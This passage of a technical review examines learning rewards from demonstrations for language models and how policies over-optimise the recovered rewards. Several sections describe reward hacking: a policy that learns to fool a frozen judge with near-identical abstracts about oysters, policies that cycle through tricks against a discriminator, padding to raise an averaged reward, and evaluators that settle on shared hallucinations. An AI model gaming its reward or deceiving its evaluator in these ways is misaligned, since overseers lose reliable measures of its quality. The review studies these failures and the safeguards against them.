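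Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. For the robots, they trained a policy on the true reward and recorded a run from each version saved at regular intervals. They gave T-REX only poor runs, for example the worst 9, 12 or 18 for a hopping robot. T-REX learned its reward from 5,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts, and they then trained a new policy on that reward plus a standard penalty for using too much force. Across the robots and games, the new policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. T-REX also worked with considerable noise in the rankings, and it could learn from a beginner's gradually improving attempts, ranked in the order they were made.

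The robot tasks suited the method because running further is always better and the demonstrations were ranked by the true reward. Few qualities keep making writing better as they increase. If the better essays also happen to be longer, extrapolation could produce a very long essay. But rankings of writing are fairly easy to collect. Sun and van der Schaar note that people find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to write a good one, and many writers have early drafts to compare with their published versions.

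Other information can replace a ranking. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if the good and bad features are specified in advance. Specifying that typing errors are bad would be enough to stop a reward model from rewarding them. Demonstrations alone can also be enough when mistakes are scattered, as with the six wrong answers, because the reward then favours what the demonstrators have in common.

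Some methods for language models already use a ranking that nobody was asked to provide. Dense-Path REINFORCE in effect ranks the finished SFT model above the copy saved halfway through training, much as T-REX ranked a beginner's later attempts above the earlier ones. The finished model is probably better at imitating the demonstrators, which isn't always the same as being better at the task. SPIN and the adversarial methods rank every demonstration above the policy's own responses. This is reasonable while the policy is worse than the demonstrators, but the ranking becomes false once the policy writes something better, and from then on training pulls the policy back toward the demonstrations.

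## What happens when a policy is trained hard against the recovered reward?

If the reward stays fixed, hard training tends to produce responses that score highly without being good. Updating the reward alongside the policy can help, but there is little direct evidence of how much when the reward comes from demonstrations. An updated reward is also harder to inspect or reuse.

Over-optimisation means raising the recovered reward past the point where true quality stops improving. It can happen even if raising the reward improved quality at first. For example, a policy might write 100-word answers while the demonstrators write about 400 words and include more useful detail. A discriminator can separate the two by length, so training on its score at first makes the answers fuller and better. But if the discriminator was never trained on 1,000-word answers, it may score them even higher, and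 the policy will then start to ramble.

### When the reward rises and accuracy doesn't

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a fixed reward model and used a second, held-out reward model to stand in for true quality. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the first model's score kept rising after the second's had begun to fall. According to Sun and van der Schaar, the gap between the two scores appeared in every setting, with reward models of different sizes and with both best-of-$N$ and reinforcement learning.

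In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a fixed reward model reached 58 per cent accuracy on mathematics problems, then fell below 52 per cent at around step 120, just as its average reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05 per cent. Updating prevented the collapse but barely improved on the fixed model's peak, so stopping that run early would have worked about as well, although a developer without a verifier wouldn't know when to stop. *Cooper* studies reward models in general, not rewards recovered from demonstrations.

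The closest measurements for a recovered reward come from R-AIRL. Fanconi and colleagues plotted the reward, the discriminator's accuracy and the share of held-out questions answered correctly while they trained Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. In some runs, the share of correct answers showed no lasting improvement even though the reward rose and the discriminator's accuracy fell, which could have indicated better solutions. This happened more often with denser rewards, and the policy trained with the dense reward scored 43.8 per cent on the test, compared with 48.1 per cent for SFT.

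These runs updated the discriminator three times for every policy update, so updating the discriminator isn't enough to make accuracy track the reward. The results also differ from the curves of Gao and colleagues, because the main failure was that accuracy didn't rise with the reward, not that it rose and then fell.

The dense reward did much more damage on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 47 points lower with it than with the sparse reward. Both scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so training for too long doesn't fully explain the dense run's low score. The failure also depends on the model, since Qwen3-4B scored 89.6 per cent with the dense reward and 90.4 per cent with the sparse one.

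When the reward is the average of all the token scores, a policy can raise it by adding harmless tokens instead of fixing mistakes. If 90 tokens score 1 and the 10 that contain a mistake score −2, the average is 0.7. Adding 100 harmless tokens that score 1 raises it to 0.85. Fanconi and colleagues don't report whether their policy padded its solutions this way.

Poor calibration before training isn't a reliable warning of a bad reward. Calibration is how closely a reward's predicted probabilities match the actual share of correct solutions. On GSM8K, the dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B was off by 45 percentage points on average, and the sparse one by 8. But on MMLU-Pro, the interval reward was off by 36 points, and the policy trained on it was still the best of the three.

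Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to errors in the reward. When Cai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, its accuracy rose and then declined with both RARO and RLVR. RLVR's verifier grades every Countdown answer accurately, so the policy in that run had no reward errors to exploit. Without this comparison, the decline would have looked like over-optimisation of RARO's reward. Cai and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the token probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training.

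### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

The most striking failure occurred in Bou and colleagues' experiment on biomedical abstracts. They gave the policy, Qwen3-8B, the same general instruction every time. In one run, a frozen copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each of the policy's abstracts with a randomly chosen real one and predicted which was real. The policy received a reward of 1 when Haiku was wrong and 0 otherwise.

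The reward rose steadily while the abstracts became less varied. By step 2,000, 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The two printed in the paper both earned the full reward. They are worded differently, but both describe a 28-day experiment on oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 mm.

The choice of oysters is odd because Haiku's training prompt said the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The policy failed when Haiku used a second prompt to judge whether abstracts were biomedical. That prompt explicitly ruled out ecology and environmental toxicology, which the training prompt didn't. A better training prompt might have closed this loophole, although the policy could then have found another.

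The solution of the KL-penalised objective shows how a fixed reward can make one theme dominate the policy's output. Suppose an oyster abstract fools Haiku 90 per cent of the time and other abstracts fool it half the time. At the KL weight used in training, 0.05, the difference of 0.4 in average reward multiplies the relative probability of oyster abstracts by $\exp(0.4/0.05)$, or about 3,000. A theme that the starting model chose once in 1,000 attempts would then make up three-quarters of the policy's output. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so the real figure would differ.) Giving the policy a different title each time would have made it harder for one theme to dominate.

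A discriminator that keeps learning removes the advantage of writing mostly about one topic. If 98 per cent of the policy's abstracts are about oysters and only one real abstract in 1,000 is, a perfect discriminator judging by topic would score an oyster abstract at $0.001/(0.001+0.98)$, or about 0.001. In the run with a co-trained Qwen3-14B discriminator, which did recover the biomedical topic, the variety of the policy's abstracts fell at first but then returned.

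However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-training, because Haiku differed from the trained discriminator in other ways. It was a different model, and it was prompted rather than trained on the demonstrations. It also compared two abstracts instead of scoring one, and gave a reward of 0 or 1 instead of a probability. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. A fairer control would train the policy against a frozen copy of the Qwen discriminator, but Bou and colleagues report no such run.

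### Keeping the discriminator useful

A discriminator trained only on the policy's latest responses may stop detecting tricks the policy has abandoned, so the policy can earn high rewards by using them again. Replay prevents this by mixing old responses into the discriminator's training. RARO takes half of the discriminator's comparisons from a store of all the policy's past answers.

Cai and colleagues removed RARO's components one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. The standard deviations are about 1.9 points.

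| Version of RARO | Accuracy (%) | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | Steady improvement |
| Separate models for policy and discriminator | 39.4 | Not described |
| No option to declare a tie | 38.6 | Not described |
| Discriminator scores one answer at a time | 36.9 | The policy's reward became much noisier |
| Discriminator gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 | The discriminator always declared a tie |
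| No replay | 35.4 | The discriminator's reward swung widely, then it declared only ties |

Without replay, RARO did no better than SFT, which scored 35.7 per cent. The swings began after about 300 steps, and Cai and colleagues found that the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the discriminator. The reported accuracy is from the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, so the policy may have been worse by the end of training.

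The evidence is stronger for some components than for others, though Cai and colleagues conclude that all are essential. Removing either replay or the discriminator's reasoning lowered the score by more than 5 points, about twice the uncertainty in the difference. The drops from removing ties or using separate models could be due to chance.

Ties are still useful because they keep training from reinforcing answers at random. If the discriminator had to guess between equally good answers, about half of the policy's 16 attempts would earn 1 and the rest 0, and training would reinforce a random half. With ties, all 16 earn the same reward, so the rewards don't push the policy to change. RARO wasn't very sensitive to the size of the tie rewards. Changing the discriminator's tie reward from 0.55 to 0.52 or 0.60, or the policy's from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.2, lowered validation accuracy by less than 2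 points.

As a side effect, replay makes the discriminator compare the demonstrations with a mix of the policy's present and past responses. In Bou and colleagues' grant experiment, a third of the generated abstracts in each discriminator batch were old ones. At that ratio, if a policy used to end 40 per cent of its poems with a moral and now matches the human rate of 10 per cent, 20 per cent of the poems in the mix would still end with one. A perfect discriminator would score a poem with a moral at $0.1/(0.1+0.2)=0.33$ and one without at $0.9/(0.9+0.8)=0.53$, so training would push the policy below the human rate. The effect fades as old responses leave the store. Bou and colleagues kept only the last 500 batches, whereas RARO keeps everything.

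Weight averaging makes the reward change more slowly. In the grant experiment, one copy of the discriminator learned from new batches, while a second copy computed the rewards. After each update, the second copy's weights moved 0.5 per cent of the way towards the first's. At that rate, closing half of a gap between the two takes about 138 updates. The policy therefore trains against a smoother reward, but any new trick it finds for getting a high reward also works for longer.

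Researchers disagree about how often to update the discriminator. RAL skips an update when the discriminator's recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 90 per cent for multiplication and 75 per cent in the other experiments. It does this to keep the discriminator from rejecting everything the policy writes, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. But the reward is fixed while updates are off, and the policy can exploit it, so RAL forces an update after 20 or 50 skips in a row. Fanconi and colleagues instead updated the discriminator three times per policy update, because they expected an under-trained discriminator to give noisy rewards that a policy could exploit.

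The difference makes sense given what each discriminator learns. Because R-AIRL matches answers, even a very accurate discriminator rewards some of the policy's solutions. RAL's discriminator learns only to tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations, so a very accurate one could reject a good answer for a trivial difference.

Researchers can also limit the reward for any one response. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to write chords using a task reward combined with $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score. The second reward is 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $D$ is 0.99. Because it has no upper limit, a few responses with $D$ close to 1 can dominate an update. RAL avoids this by using $D$ itself as the reward, since $D$ never exceeds 1.

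R-AIRL's reward is also unbounded, and Fanconi and colleagues clip it. When they varied the clipping limits for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, accuracy ranged from 52 to 58 per cent with no clear pattern. The version without clipping scored 58 per cent. Clipping therefore made little difference in this test, perhaps because replay and the extra discriminator updates already kept training stable.

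The KL penalty acts on the policy instead of the discriminator. It keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward is more likely to be accurate, but a large enough reward outweighs it. A policy that always chose a theme it used to choose once in 1,000 attempts would have a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, about 6.9. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty would be 0.35, less than the 0.4 gained in the oyster example. The run with the frozen judge collapsed even though it used that weight, the highest in Bou and colleagues' experiments.

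RARO's ablations cover replay and ties but not the KL penalty, and Bou and colleagues didn't test their safeguards separately. A developer who copies the full RAL method therefore can't tell which parts matter.

None of these safeguards helps with a fault that the discriminator can't detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared hallucinations, and recommends checking them against outside preferences or keeping the competition between them strong. Competition may not be enough, since more training couldn't have taught the discriminator to recognise the invented findings in the grant abstracts. Updating the discriminator can work well when it has the relevant information, as in VARL's reduction of test-editing.

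### The price of a reward that keeps moving

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* acknowledges that a moving reward makes training less stable. This happens because the policy is always improving at a task that has since changed. A moving reward also makes progress hard to measure. A score of 0.5 may mean that the policy writes as well as the demonstrators, or that the discriminator has stopped learning. If the average stays at 0.5 for 1,000 steps, the policy may or may not have improved during that time.

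The reward is hard to inspect for the same reason. The policy's final behaviour depends on the whole sequence of rewards it was trained on, so examining the last discriminator can't fully explain it.

Ng and Russell valued rewards partly because they expected them to transfer to new settings, which is what the moving reward does worst. Once the policy moralises as often as the human poets, a perfect discriminator gives no weight to morals. Using that discriminator to train a different model, one that moralises in 90 per cent of its poems, would do nothing to discourage the habit.

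Replay helps here because it keeps the discriminator able to recognise old faults. R-AIRL's discriminators were trained with replay and with labels based partly on correct answers, and their rewards did transfer between datasets and models when used to choose among answers. Those labels stay meaningful as the policy improves. For essays, a developer could train a new discriminator after the policy has finished training, using outputs saved from every stage and from other models. That reward would be fixed, so easier to examine, but a policy trained hard against it could exploit it.

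### How large a gain guarantees an improvement

Li, Vu and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy can be misled by a fixed reward. Let $r$ be the true reward for each token and $\hat r$ the recovered one, and let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average total that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. For any text $s$ and next token $a$, let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the policy reaches $s$ and adds $a$. When training changes $\pi$ into $\pi'$, the true gain is

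$$J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)=\underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\pi')-J_{\hat r}(\pi)}_{\text{gain in recovered reward}}+\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi'}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big)$$

The last sum is the damage or benefit from errors in the reward. A response has at most $H$ tokens, so the values of $\rho$ for each policy add up to at most $H$, and the differences between the two policies add up to at most $2H$. If the largest error for any token is $\varepsilon$, then

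$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\text{gain in recovered reward}-2H\varepsilon$$

With responses of 500 tokens and an error of at most 0.01 per token, the bound guarantees improvement only if the recovered reward rises by more than 10. That is an average gain of more than 0.02 per token, or twice the largest error.

An error of 0.01 would be very small. In Dense-Path REINFORCE, the reward is the logarithm of a ratio between two checkpoints' probabilities, so an error of 0.01 means the ratio is off by 1 per cent. If the ratio is off by a factor of two for even one token, the error is 0.69 and the required gain is 693. The bound uses the largest error in any context, including contexts that neither policy reaches. It also includes harmless differences, since two rewards can differ greatly at individual tokens and still favour the same policies.

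The factor of $2H$ is realistic for text, though it too looks pessimistic. The state contains everything written so far, so two responses that begin with different words never share a later state. Li, Vu and colleagues found that their trained policy differed most from the SFT model near the start of its responses, where a change affects every state that follows.

The guarantee is stronger for a policy that stays close to its starting point. If the probability of any set of responses changes by at most $\delta$, the required gain falls from $2H\varepsilon$ to $2H\delta\varepsilon$. In the example, $\delta=0.1$ would reduce it from 10 to 1. Pinsker's inequality shows that $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 0.02 for the whole response would keep $\delta$ within 0.1. At a divergence of 2 or more, the inequality no longer improves the bound. Dense-Path REINFORCE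 used such a small KL weight that the penalty for a divergence of 2 would have been only 0.00002 in reward.
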